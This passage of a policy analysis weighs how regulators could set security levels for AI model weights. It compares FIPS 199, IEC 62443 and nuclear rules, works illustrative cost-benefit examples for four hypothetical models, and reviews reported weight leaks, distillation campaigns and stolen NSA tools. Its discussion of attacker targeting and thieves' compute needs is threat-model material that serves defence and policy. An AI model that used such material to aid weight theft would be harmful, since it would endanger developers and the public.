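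NIST deliberately left the attacker out when categorising systems. Ed Roback, who led its computer security work, said that every federal system faced some threat and that the threat changed every day, according to Nextgov's *NIST releases draft security standard* (2003). He therefore thought it most prudent to base the category on the potential harm to the agency and to the people whose information it held. After categorising a system, however, an agency still has to assess the risk to it, and NIST wants that assessment to include information about threats and vulnerabilities.

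FIPS 199 defines impact more broadly than the harm a stolen model could do to the public. It also counts damage to the agency's own operations and assets, and its definition of confidentiality covers proprietary information. A model that was harmless to the public could therefore receive a high rating if its theft would severely damage its owner. A regulator that applied the same method to AI companies would have to decide whether to count such private losses.

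IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, instead defines its levels by the attacker. They are called security levels, like RAND's, but there are only four, and the numbers don't correspond to RAND's.

| IEC 62443 level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental breaches |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
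| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to these systems and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, skills specific to these systems and high motivation |

The owner divides the installation into zones, assesses the risk in each and chooses a target security level (SL) for each. In a waterworks, the zone that controls how much chlorine goes into the water might need SL 3, while SL 1 could be enough for the display in the visitor centre. The owner considers both the likelihood and the consequences of an attack, so a determined attacker doesn't by itself make SL 4 necessary.

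FIPS 199 and IEC 62443 therefore use the same considerations in a different order. Under FIPS 199, an agency first rates the harm and then considers the threat when it assesses the risk. Under IEC 62443, the owner of an industrial site starts with a scale of attackers and uses the risk assessment to choose a level on it. RAND's scale for model weights also ranks attackers, but it doesn't include a way to choose the level, so a regulator that adopts it also needs something like the IEC risk assessment.

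### What carries over to model weights

The distinction between biosafety and biosecurity applies well to AI. A developer might let approved virologists use a model with fewer refusals, as a laboratory lets trained staff handle a virus. The developer would still have to protect the weights from theft as strictly as before. A model that only the developer's staff may use poses little risk of misuse by customers, but its theft could do as much harm as the theft of one offered to customers.

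Regulators could also use DOE's idea of attractiveness to better assess attacker interest. They would ask how useful the weights are to someone who wants to do harm, and how much work would remain after the theft. A model that guides beginners through making a weapon is like uranium metal, because a thief could use it almost immediately. A model that automates AI research is more like uranium oxide for a criminal group, which would still need data centres and researchers, but closer to metal for a state that already has both. The attractiveness of weights therefore depends more on who steals them than the attractiveness of uranium does.

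The difference between hazard and attackers' interest matters little for the nuclear table because few people would steal bomb material for a peaceful purpose. Model weights have many profitable uses that harm nobody, so a regulator who assumed that every thief wanted to cause a disaster would demand far too much security for the airline's pricing model.

A design basis threat would be useful for AI too. Under the EU Code, each signatory has to work out for itself whether to expect an attack by a state. A government could instead describe the attackers that developers of hazardous models must withstand, and update the description as its intelligence services learned more. Developers would still need to test what their models can do, but they would no longer have to estimate the priorities of foreign spy agencies. But a developer might be reluctant to accept a description written by another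 country's government.

A nuclear site can move into a lower security category by keeping less material, but quantity limits like this don't work for model weights. A thief who steals one complete copy has the whole model and can make as many more copies as they can store. Living pathogens are a closer comparison because a thief can grow more from a small sample. The US select agent rules exempt small amounts of toxins but set no minimum quantity for viruses and bacteria. Similarly, every usable copy of a model's weights, including backups and copies on a supplier's servers, needs the full required level of security.

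Inventories are also much less useful for weights. If two kilograms of uranium disappear, a careful inventory should show the loss, and the police may recover the metal. After someone copies a weight file, the original is still in place and the inventory is still correct. The developer has to notice the copying, for example from access records or an unusual flow of data out of the building. Even if it catches the thief, it cannot be sure it has found every copy. This is a reason to spend more on preventing theft than a nuclear site would for the same harm.

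Uranium-233 has a half-life of about 160,000 years, so a security category that is right for it today will stay right for as long as anyone guards it. Model weights, by contrast, can become much less valuable to competitors within months, although the danger, as Nevo argued, can last longer. A regulator should therefore lower the required level when the marginal harm of a theft has fallen, rather than when the model reaches a certain age. That harm may fall, for instance, because people can download an equally capable model or because defenders have made the attack ineffective.

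The US reviews its list of select agents every two years, and in 2013 its chemical security programme was on course to take most of a decade to approve facilities' security plans. Both would be too slow for AI, because a developer could train, release and replace several models while waiting for a decision on the first.

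## Three rules applied to four models

The combined rule depends on whether a thief is likely to try and whether the theft could lead to serious harm. It treats both as yes-or-no questions, although a 2 per cent chance of an attempt is very different from an 80 per cent chance, and one disaster can be a thousand times worse than another. A regulator could instead estimate the probability and the size of the harm, and choose the level of security that minimises the sum of its cost and the expected harm that remains.

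### The yearly cost of a security level

The yearly cost of keeping a model at level L is:

**cost of security at L + the sum, over all attackers, of (chance of an attempt × chance of success at L × harm to the public)**

All the inputs below are illustrative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025, so a regulator could not simply count past thefts. Amounts are in millions of euros, and security costs include only what a developer spends beyond SL2.

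| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' chance of success | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| States' chance of success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Yearly cost of security | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The four models differ in who wants them and in what a thief could do with them. Each harm figure is an average that includes thefts that cause no harm.

| Model | Chance that criminals try in a year | Chance that states try in a year | Harm if criminals steal it | Harm if states steal it |
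|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: video generator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| B: biological design model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 500 |
| C: chatbot that helps novices build weapons | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 20 |
| D: model that automates AI research | 0.5 | 0.8 | 500 | 1,000 |

### Real models that resemble A and B

Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is a good example of a model like A. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026) reported that Kling's monthly revenue had passed $20 million. Revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was more than RMB850 million, over three times the figure a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). Investors put nearly $3 billion into the business in July, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI raises nearly $3 billion in funding* (2026).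 The US$18 billion valuation in Jiang's *China’s Kling AI nears US$3 billion round at US$18 billion valuation* (2026) came from unnamed sources.

The harm from stealing A would be real but limited. The *Sora System Card*, which covers OpenAI's comparable generator, lists the misuse of people's likenesses and misleading or explicit videos as possible new risks. *Creating with Sora safely*, which notes that Sora has been unavailable since April 2026, describes hidden markers that identified each video as AI-generated. A thief who ran the weights privately could leave such markers out. This could help with fraud or harassment, but it would not help anyone start an epidemic.

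Models like B are less well known. One would be a model that generates DNA sequences, which a laboratory had trained on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants and then kept private. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, also generates DNA sequences, but its developers left those viruses out of the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. They also published the weights, which therefore don't need protection from theft.

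C and D correspond roughly to the abilities in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and its research thresholds.

### The best level for each model

For B at SL2, criminals cause an average of €100 million of harm a year (0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000) and states cause €4.5 million (0.01 × 0.9 × 500). At SL3 these figures fall to €20 million and €3 million, and security costs €10 million, for a total of €33 million. At SL4 the harm falls to €4.75 million but security costs €60 million, which raises the total to €64.75 million, so SL3 is best.

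The same calculation gives these totals for all four models:

| Model | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.54 | 10.56 | 60.13 | SL2 |
| B | 104.5 | 33 | 64.75 | SL3 |
| C | 164.4 | 49.6 | 68.4 | SL3 |
| D | 845 | 515 | 185 | SL4 |

Models B and C need the same security level for different reasons. Hardly anyone tries to steal B, but one theft by criminals could be disastrous. States very often try to steal C, but they do little harm with it, so most of the benefit of securing C comes from stopping criminals.

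For D, even SL4 leaves €125 million of expected harm a year, nearly all of it from states. If SL5 cut the states' chance of success to 3 per cent, it would prevent another €96 million of harm a year and would be worth having if it cost up to that much more than SL4. For now, though, a developer may be unable to buy SL5 at any price.

### What hazard and interest would require on their own

To compare the two simpler rules with these results, each needs an exact form.

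- **Hazard rule:** take the larger of the model's two harm figures. Require SL2 if it is below 10, SL3 if it is at least 10 but below 1,000, and SL4 if it is 1,000 or more.
- **Interest rule:** require SL4 if states have at least a 10 per cent chance of trying in a year. Otherwise, require SL3 if criminals do. If neither does, require SL2.

| Model | Hazard rule | Interest rule | Lowest-cost level | Extra cost of hazard rule | Extra cost of interest rule |
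|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SL2 | SL4 | SL2 | 0 | 58.59 |
| B | SL4 | SL2 | SL3 | 31.75 | 71.5 |
| C | SL4 | SL4 | SL3 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| D | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | 0 | 0 |

The hazard rule does better here, but a different mix of models could change that. The cut-offs are also arbitrary, and others might work.

Different cut-offs would not fix the hazard rule or the interest rule. D needs SL4 and its worst harm is 1,000, so a hazard rule that gives D the right level must also require SL4 for B, whose worst harm is 10,000, even though B needs less. Criminals and states are both more likely to try to steal A than B, yet B needs more protection, so no cut-offs on interest can give both models the right level.

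A hazard rule that scores each kind of thief separately does much better. Suppose a regulator required SL3 whenever the harm from theft by criminals would be at least 750, and SL4 whenever the harm from theft by states would reach the same level. Model A would get SL2, models B and C would get SL3, and model D would get SL4. The regulator wouldn't need to estimate how likely an attempt was. This is close to how Anthropic used its old weapons thresholds, which specified whom the model would help.

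Even this version can require too much security when very few attackers want a model. If attempts on B were ten times rarer, SL2 would cost €10.45 million a year and SL3 €12.3 million, so the extra security would no longer pay for itself. The separate-score rule would still require SL3, though the mistake would cost less than €2 million a year.

The estimates of attackers' interest do not have to be precise. If states remain half as likely as criminals to try to steal B, SL3 is best as long as the chance of criminals trying in a year is between about 0.25 and 5.5 per cent. An analyst could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still choose the right level.

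### When the developer would pay for security anyway

The calculation for A includes only harm to the public. Suppose each theft also costs the developer €100 million in lost sales. At SL2 the developer can expect 0.52 thefts a year (0.25 by criminals and 0.27 by states), which would cost it €52 million. SL3 brings the total down to €33 million, including the cost of security, while SL4 would cost €65.5 million. The developer therefore chooses SL3 even if no rule requires it, although SL2 is enough to protect the public.

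The harm view relies on this commercial motive. A's developer would choose SL3 if a theft would cost it between about €34 million and €286 million. B's developer would pay for SL3 only if a theft would cost it more than about €909 million, so B, like the university's virus model, needs a rule.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied how much a single firm should spend on security. They calculated the firm's expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds without extra protection, and the loss if it does. Spending lowers the chance of success, but each further euro lowers it less than the one before, so the firm should stop when another euro would prevent less than a euro of expected loss.

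Their best-known result is that a firm should never spend more on security than about 37 per cent of its expected loss, under two broad sets of assumptions about how fast spending lowers the risk. A's developer spends €10 million against an expected loss of €52 million, which is well below this limit. They also found that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, because extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect.

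*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the security of AI systems that firms deploy rather than the theft of weights. It similarly finds that extra defence is not worth buying for a firm until the AI's capability multiplied by the size of the possible loss passes a certain value. Both models describe what is best for the firm, so neither can show how much security the public needs when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

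### When a state's copy is more costly than it seems

Model A's required security level is low only if a state could do no more than €2 million of harm with a video generator. People who worry about national advantage might put the figure much higher. OpenAI described Sora as a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world. If that is right, a stolen generator could be useful for training robots or weapons systems.

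SL3 becomes the best level for A if the harm from a state's copy is above about €102 million, and SL4 becomes the best above about €369 million. SL4 prevents 0.135 more thefts by states each year than SL3, so at about €369 million per theft, the additional harm it prevents equals its extra cost of €50 million.

The interest rule would then give the right answer, but only because the harm to the public had changed, regardless of what the state stood to gain.

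These figures also show why a regulator shouldn't treat 37 per cent as a general limit. If a copy of A in a state's hands would cost the public €400 million, the expected harm at SL2 is €109 million a year. SL4 is then the cheapest choice, even though it costs €60 million, or 55 per cent of that expected harm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* mentions other exceptions to the limit and proofs that extend it to many more cases. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. In that model, a defender may sensibly spend as much as the whole potential loss.

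### When states let a model leak

A state does little harm with C itself, but a copy that leaked to criminals would cause €1,000 million of harm.

**Example – A leak in one theft out of ten**

If 10 per cent of the copies that states steal end up with criminals, the average harm from a theft by a state rises from €20 million to €120 million. The total yearly cost is then €97.6 million at SL3 and €80.4 million at SL4, so C should have SL4.

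The lowest-cost level for C depends heavily on how often stolen copies leak. The two levels cost the same when about 5 per cent of thefts by states lead to a leak. Above that rate, the hazard rule and the interest rule both give the right level for C.

Leaks make less difference for the other models. Model A would do little more harm if it reached more people. States so rarely try to steal model B that SL4 would become the best level only if about 70 per cent of their stolen copies leaked.

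### Attackers who change their target

So far, we have assumed that the chance of an attempted theft is the same whatever the developer does. Real attackers can look at the defences and choose another target. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) analysed this problem for a defender who has several places to protect and does not know which one an attacker prefers. They found that the defender should sometimes leave a place undefended, and can even do better by leaving a place easier to attack when making it safer would cost nothing.

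Bier (2005), in an earlier summary with the same main title, explains why. The attacker can make only one attack, sees how well each target is defended, and multiplies what it would gain from each by the chance of success. Making one target safer therefore sends some attackers to the others. If the safer target matters little and the others matter a lot, the defender makes things worse.

**Example – Protecting the wrong model**

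A criminal group can attack A or C this year, but not both. A is worth 30 to the group and C is worth 50. The group chooses the target with the higher average gain.

| Level of A | Level of C | Average gain from attacking A | Average gain from attacking C | Target | Average harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | SL2 | 15 | 25 | C | 500 |
| SL2 | SL3 | 15 | 5 | A | 2 |
| SL3 | SL3 | 3 | 5 | C | 100 |

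Better security for C, the weapons model, leads criminals to target A, the video generator, instead, where they do little damage. If A's developer then moves to SL3 as well, the criminals go back to targeting C.

This is a serious objection to strict rules for models that are valuable but harmless. Such rules cost money and may make dangerous models more attractive to attackers by comparison. This can also happen without a rule, because A's developer has commercial reasons to choose SL3. A regulator might then need to raise C to SL4, which would reduce the average gain from attacking C to 1, and the criminals would return to A.

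Bier also found that separate owners tend to spend too much when each can push attacks onto the others. When one owner improves its defences, the next has to keep up, and the extra spending exceeds the reduction in total harm. Her owners bear the full loss from an attack on their own property, but AI developers bear only part of it, which leads them to spend too little. Telling which effect is stronger requires knowing how often thieves change targets. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, added the diversion of attacks to Gordon and Loeb's model, so an analyst could use it to study both effects together.

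Deflection is likely to matter more for criminals than for leading states. A state that can run a hundred or more OC4 operations a year can attack both A and C, so a stronger defence at one company need not increase the danger to another.

### Attackers who give up or try harder

An attacker may also decide that no target is worth attacking. Suppose that in the example an attack costs the criminals 6, including the risk of arrest. With both models at SL3, neither attack would be worthwhile, and the group would do something else. Securing A would then help protect the public after all.

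Raising the cost of an attack can make defences more or less worthwhile, depending on how much attacks already cost. Bier found that when attacks are cheap, a small increase in their cost makes security more valuable, because better defences can then deter an attacker completely. When attacks are already expensive, few people attempt them, so extra defences prevent little.

Hausken, in an article also called *Choosing what to protect*, points out that Bier and her colleagues do not model how much effort an attacker puts into an attack. Zhuang and Bier (2007) also think that effort needs to be predicted. This matters most for D, because a state that failed to get past SL4 with an ordinary operation might make the theft a top priority.

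If extra effort raised the state's chance of success at SL4 from 15 to 50 per cent, the yearly cost of protecting D at SL4 would rise from €185 million to €465 million. That is still below the €515 million at SL3, where the state would not need the extra effort. But if the state's chance at SL4 rose above about 56 per cent, SL4 would cost more than SL3, and the developer would need either SL5 or a way to make the theft less attractive.

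### Many laboratories with the same model

As the number of equally attractive targets grows, each one becomes less likely to be attacked, while the cost of protecting it stays the same. Bier concludes that past a certain number it is best to defend none of them. This is uncomfortable for biological models, because if enough of them were equally attractive, all of them would be left undefended.

**Example – Ten copies of model B**

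Ten laboratories each hold a model equivalent to B, and thieves spread the same number of attempts evenly among them. At SL2, the harm for each laboratory is a tenth of what it would be for B alone, so each laboratory's total is €10.45 million, compared with €12.3 million at SL3. Each laboratory should therefore stay at SL2, and the public can expect €104.5 million of harm a year.

If the laboratories shared one model on one protected server, they would pay the €10 million for SL3 only once, and the total would fall to €33 million, even if all the attempts targeted that server.

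A regulator that looked at the laboratories one at a time would miss this solution. Protecting nine of them but not the tenth would also be a mistake, because thieves could target the tenth instead.

### Whether to publish the levels

In the model by Bier and colleagues, the defender does better by making its defences public. An attacker who knows the most important targets are well protected will attack a less important one. Developers could get this benefit by publishing an AI model's security level without describing the measures behind it.

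But the attacker in their model already knows what each target is worth to the defender. Bier warns that secrecy can help when attackers don't know this, because they may learn what is valuable from what the defender protects. Thieves often can't tell which AI models are dangerous. If a government published a list of models that needed SL4 because of their hazard, thieves could use it to find the dangerous ones. Their model also leaves out the fact that some hackers prefer well-defended targets for the challenge.

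A developer of a well-known research model reveals little by announcing strong security, since everyone already expects states to want the model. The developer of an obscure model like B may be wiser to tell only the regulator about its security.

### Problems with multiplying the numbers

The yearly cost uses a formula that US officials have applied to terrorism: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised methods of this kind, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used. One of its objections is that multiplying the three numbers ignores possible correlations between them.

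**Example – Thieves who know more than the developer**

A developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden ability that would let criminals cause €1,000 million of harm. Otherwise the model is harmless, so the average harm is €100 million.

Criminals will find out about the ability if it exists. They will then certainly try to steal the model, but they will never try otherwise, so the average chance of an attempt is also 10 per cent.

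Every attempt is on a dangerous model, so the expected harm at SL2 is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000, or €50 million a year. The total cost at SL3 is €20 million, so SL3 is the right level. Multiplying the averages instead gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or €5 million of harm a year at SL2, and a total cost of €11 million at SL3, which makes SL2 wrongly look best.

The remedy is to calculate the cost separately for the dangerous case and the harmless case, then weight each result by the probability of its case. This matters especially for AI because a model's hazard and attackers' interest in it often rise together.

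Cox also objects that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. If criminals steal two equally capable weapons models, the second theft may do little extra harm, but the formula counts both in full. Gordon and Loeb make the same point in a footnote about attacks on one asset when only the first success causes a loss. The difference is small for A's developer. If the developer could lose its €100 million only once a year, SL2 would cost it about €45 million instead of €52 million, and SL3 would still be the best choice.

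A "30 per cent chance of an attempt" could refer to either an untargeted attack or one that a team spends a year on, so an analyst should estimate the chance separately for each of RAND's operational capacities.

Cox recommends predicting how an intelligent attacker would best respond to each possible defence and choosing a defence accordingly, rather than assigning a fixed probability to the attacker's actions. The example with A and C applies this method on a small scale. A regulator could do the same for a few leading developers, though it would need to know what each attacker wants. It would use attacker interest to predict which models thieves will target, and harm to decide which thefts it should try hardest to prevent.

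### Rare catastrophes

The yearly cost is the same for a 1 per cent chance of losing €10,000 million as for a certain loss of €100 million. Gordon and Loeb also treat such losses as equal, and for that reason say that their model does not cover catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster they might not recover from.

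B is the clearest case. If a government weighted B's harms at about 2.7 times their average value, SL3 and SL4 would cost the same, and at any higher weight SL4 would be best. The hazard rule's answer for B could therefore be right even when hardly anyone wants the model. But the government would be choosing SL4 because it was especially unwilling to risk an epidemic, and it should be able to explain why it would not pay the same premium to prevent other disasters of that size.

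## What thieves have sought and what happens after a theft

Leaks, thefts and copying of AI models since 2022 provide some evidence of how likely a state is to try to steal a particular model and how likely the stolen copy is to leak, though neither probability is known. Estimates of how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones help show how long a theft matters.

### No confirmed theft by a state

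As of December 2026, no state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper from autumn 2026, reported few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had just asked five American companies for data on every known attempt. He cited both the harm of theft and the interest of attackers, writing that a hostile group could endanger humanity with stolen weights and that China could use them to wipe out the American lead.

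Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. This is one former employee's unconfirmed opinion, and even if he is right, the spies may not have taken any weights.

Companies also don't always announce thefts. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from its internal messaging system, but did not reach the systems that held the code for its GPT models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* explains that the company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* made the incident public more than a year later. A state that stole weights without the developer noticing would have even less reason to reveal the theft.

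The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets did not involve weights either. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with technology companies in China. A rival with its own engineers may want this know-how more than a copy of one model.

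### Whether attackers prefer dangerous models

The known leaks don't show that attackers mostly want the most hazardous models. If attackers did mostly want those models, a rule based on hazard and a rule based on attackers' interest would usually require the same level of security.

In October 2022 someone reportedly stole the image generators of NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In early 2023 Meta allowed only approved researchers to download its language model LLaMA, but the full model was on a public file-sharing network within days, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) noted in a letter to Meta. In January 2024 an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared on an internet forum. The company's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak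 of new open source AI model*.

RAND cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. Both models were attractive because they were good at writing, and neither would obviously help someone plan a mass killing. The music generator Suno was an even less dangerous target. In 2025 a hacker obtained some of its source code, which reportedly showed how the company had collected millions of songs, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Suno said most of the code was out of date.

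One case from 2026 suggests that a model's danger can attract people. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, out of general release, but a small group reportedly gained access to it without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* repeats an anonymous member's claim that the group was interested in "playing around with new models" and did not want to cause havoc. There is no report that the group took the weights. But its members might not have bothered with a model that anyone could use, and publicity about a model's dangers can make curious people want to try it.

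These cases can't show how often attackers seek out dangerous models. Few models before 2025 could have given serious help with a weapon or a major cyber attack, so thieves had little opportunity to seek them out. The leaks also became known mainly because someone made the files public, and a person who wanted a model for an attack would have kept quiet.

Weights can also leak when nobody is trying to steal them. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The mistake did not expose any weights, but a similar one could. A rule based only on attacker interest would give an obscure model little protection against such accidents.

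### What rivals and criminals have copied

Distillation provides more evidence about interest. A company that trains its model on the answers of another company's model never gets the original weights, but its choice of models to copy shows what it wants.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA said six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 from models made by Anthropic,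 OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

They allegedly wanted mostly commercial abilities. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot copied from 18 American models to make its own models better at coding, data analysis, interpreting images and completing long tasks. StepFun sought reasoning and coding, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Neither article mentions any interest in weapons. But models that are good at coding are often good at finding software flaws too, so a company can copy a hazardous ability unintentionally.

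The accusations come from the companies whose models were copied and from a government that competes with China, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The Chinese state's involvement is also unclear. The agencies thought the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, and CyberScoop describes them as tacitly encouraged but not directed. The campaigns are therefore better evidence of what Chinese companies want than of what Chinese intelligence services would make a top priority.

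Distillation could reduce the demand for stolen weights, because a company that can copy most of a model's useful abilities by training on its answers has less reason to risk a break-in. If developers stop the copying, theft becomes more attractive, so a regulator that pushes them to prevent distillation should expect more attempts to steal the weights.

Criminals also seem to be motivated by money. In 2026 investigators at Google and its security company Mandiant found criminals running AI models through other companies' cloud accounts, with bills of up to $1 million. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an underground service that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for legitimate subscriptions. The sellers have a reason to want whichever model their customers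 will pay for, whether or not it is dangerous.

So far, attackers' interest has followed general ability and commercial value more closely than hazard. Leading general-purpose models have more of all three, so the two rules will often require similar security for them. The record is a much weaker guide to specialised models like model B, the biological design model, because no known case involves one.

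### What people did with what they took

The combined rule also depends on whether thieves keep what they steal. The known cases had quite different endings.

| What they took | Who took it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models (2022) | Unknown | Copies circulated on the internet |
| LLaMA's weights (2023) | Unknown | Anyone could download the model, and people built new tools on it |
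| A Mistral model's weights (2024) | A customer's employee | Forum users downloaded and tested the model |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | A small group that included a contractor's worker | Private use, by the group's own account |
| Access to models in cloud accounts (2026) | Criminal groups | Resale to subscribers |
| Answers from American models (2024–2026) | Chinese companies, according to US agencies | New models, many of which the companies published |

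All three sets of weights became public, and their owners could not get them back. In November 2022, a month after the NovelAI leak, the company's owner was still asking Google to remove a link to the files. A user posted a copy of the request on Hugging Face, in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. In most of the tests that users ran, the leaked Mistral model matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

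All three stolen models in the table leaked, but we can't conclude that every stolen model will. The table leaves out thefts that were kept secret, and the Mistral leaker, at least, seems to have been an enthusiast who wanted to share the model, while an intelligence service would normally want to keep it secret.

The public harm from these leaks appears to have been modest. Hawley and Blumenthal feared that criminals would use LLaMA for fraud and malware, and found that it would write a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses they could cite by June 2023 were dating profiles and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers built on LLaMA and then took down because it gave wrong and troubling answers. A leak of a weapons model could do much more harm, so the LLaMA leak is evidence of how weights spread but little evidence of how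 much harm would follow.

A leak may also help bad actors more than publication would. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* predicted that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. The Stanford team did hold back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta. If a developer publishes a model, people working on defences can use it too.

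Criminals who steal weights may prefer to sell access to the model and keep the file, because a buyer who had the file could set up a competing service. For the public, this can be nearly as bad as a leak, since a terrorist who can pay $60 for access needs only an answer to a question. One underground service ran on stolen accounts, and the account owners cut off access when they noticed, which probably caused several of its outages. A service that ran on stolen weights would not depend on accounts that someone else could cut off.

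### How a state might let a stolen model spread

A state that stole weights might still let its companies publish a model based on them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on abilities extracted from American models. It also described China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy backed by state money. If both findings are right, companies have already copied abilities from closed American models and made them available to everyone, with official support.

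**Example – Publishing a copy without the stolen file**

A state steals a model's weights and lends them to a national AI company. The company has the stolen model answer a hundred million questions and trains a new model on the answers. It then publishes the new model as its own.

The stolen file has never left the state's computers, and the developer would find it hard to prove the theft. But anyone can now download a model with most of the stolen model's abilities, possibly including the dangerous ones.

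A leak rate that counted only copies of the original file would miss this route.

China's policy may now be moving the other way. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese government had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. A state that restricts what its own companies may publish is less likely to let them publish something made from a stolen cyber model, though it could still use the stolen model itself.

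### Stolen state hacking tools

Governments have failed to keep dangerous software secret before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Within three months, other attackers had used them in two worldwide malware outbreaks, WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which caused damage that US officials put at about $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

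The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the same tools since March 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The Chinese group had kept the tools for its own operations, but its secrecy became irrelevant once one other holder released them to everyone.

Insiders have passed on such tools too. A former CIA programmer gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing material about them in 2017. In October 2025 a former manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker tools intended for the US government and its allies. These cases weaken the assumption that a state's copy is safe because the state wants to keep it. The copy's safety depends on the staff and computers of the agency holding it, and other states will have reasons to try to steal it.

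There are several differences between hacking tools and model weights, and most of them suggest that weights would leak less often:

- An agency has to use a hacking tool on other people's computers, where a victim may find it and copy it. It can use a stolen model on its own servers, without showing anyone the weights.
- Hacking tools are small files that run on ordinary computers. The weights of a leading model are far larger, so they are harder to copy unnoticed and fewer people can run them.
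- Publicity-seekers could release the NSA's tools to embarrass the agency. A stolen model would embarrass the thief as well as the developer, which might make it more tempting to expose.

A leaked model could be worse than leaked hacking tools, though. Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tools, and computers that had installed it were protected. No similar patch exists for instructions that help someone make a nerve agent.

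The comparison shows that well-protected agencies can lose secret software, but it gives no leak rate because nobody knows how many stolen tools stayed secret. For model C, the chatbot that helps novices build weapons, the best security level changed when about 5 per cent of states' copies leaked. The public evidence is consistent with a leak rate above or below that figure.

### The computing power a thief needs

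What a thief can do with the weights also depends on the computers available. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a million words of answers would cost less than $7. But a price like this normally assumes many users share the machines. A thief working alone has to pay for a whole server, even if it is idle most of the time.

**Example – One server or ten thousand**

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has barely enough memory to hold them. If a chip rents for €3 an hour, the server costs €24 an hour, or about €210,000 a year.

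Someone who wants help with one weapon could rent the server for 40 hours for less than €1,000. A state that wants to run 10,000 copies of the model for AI research would need 80,000 chips, which would cost about €2.1 billion a year.

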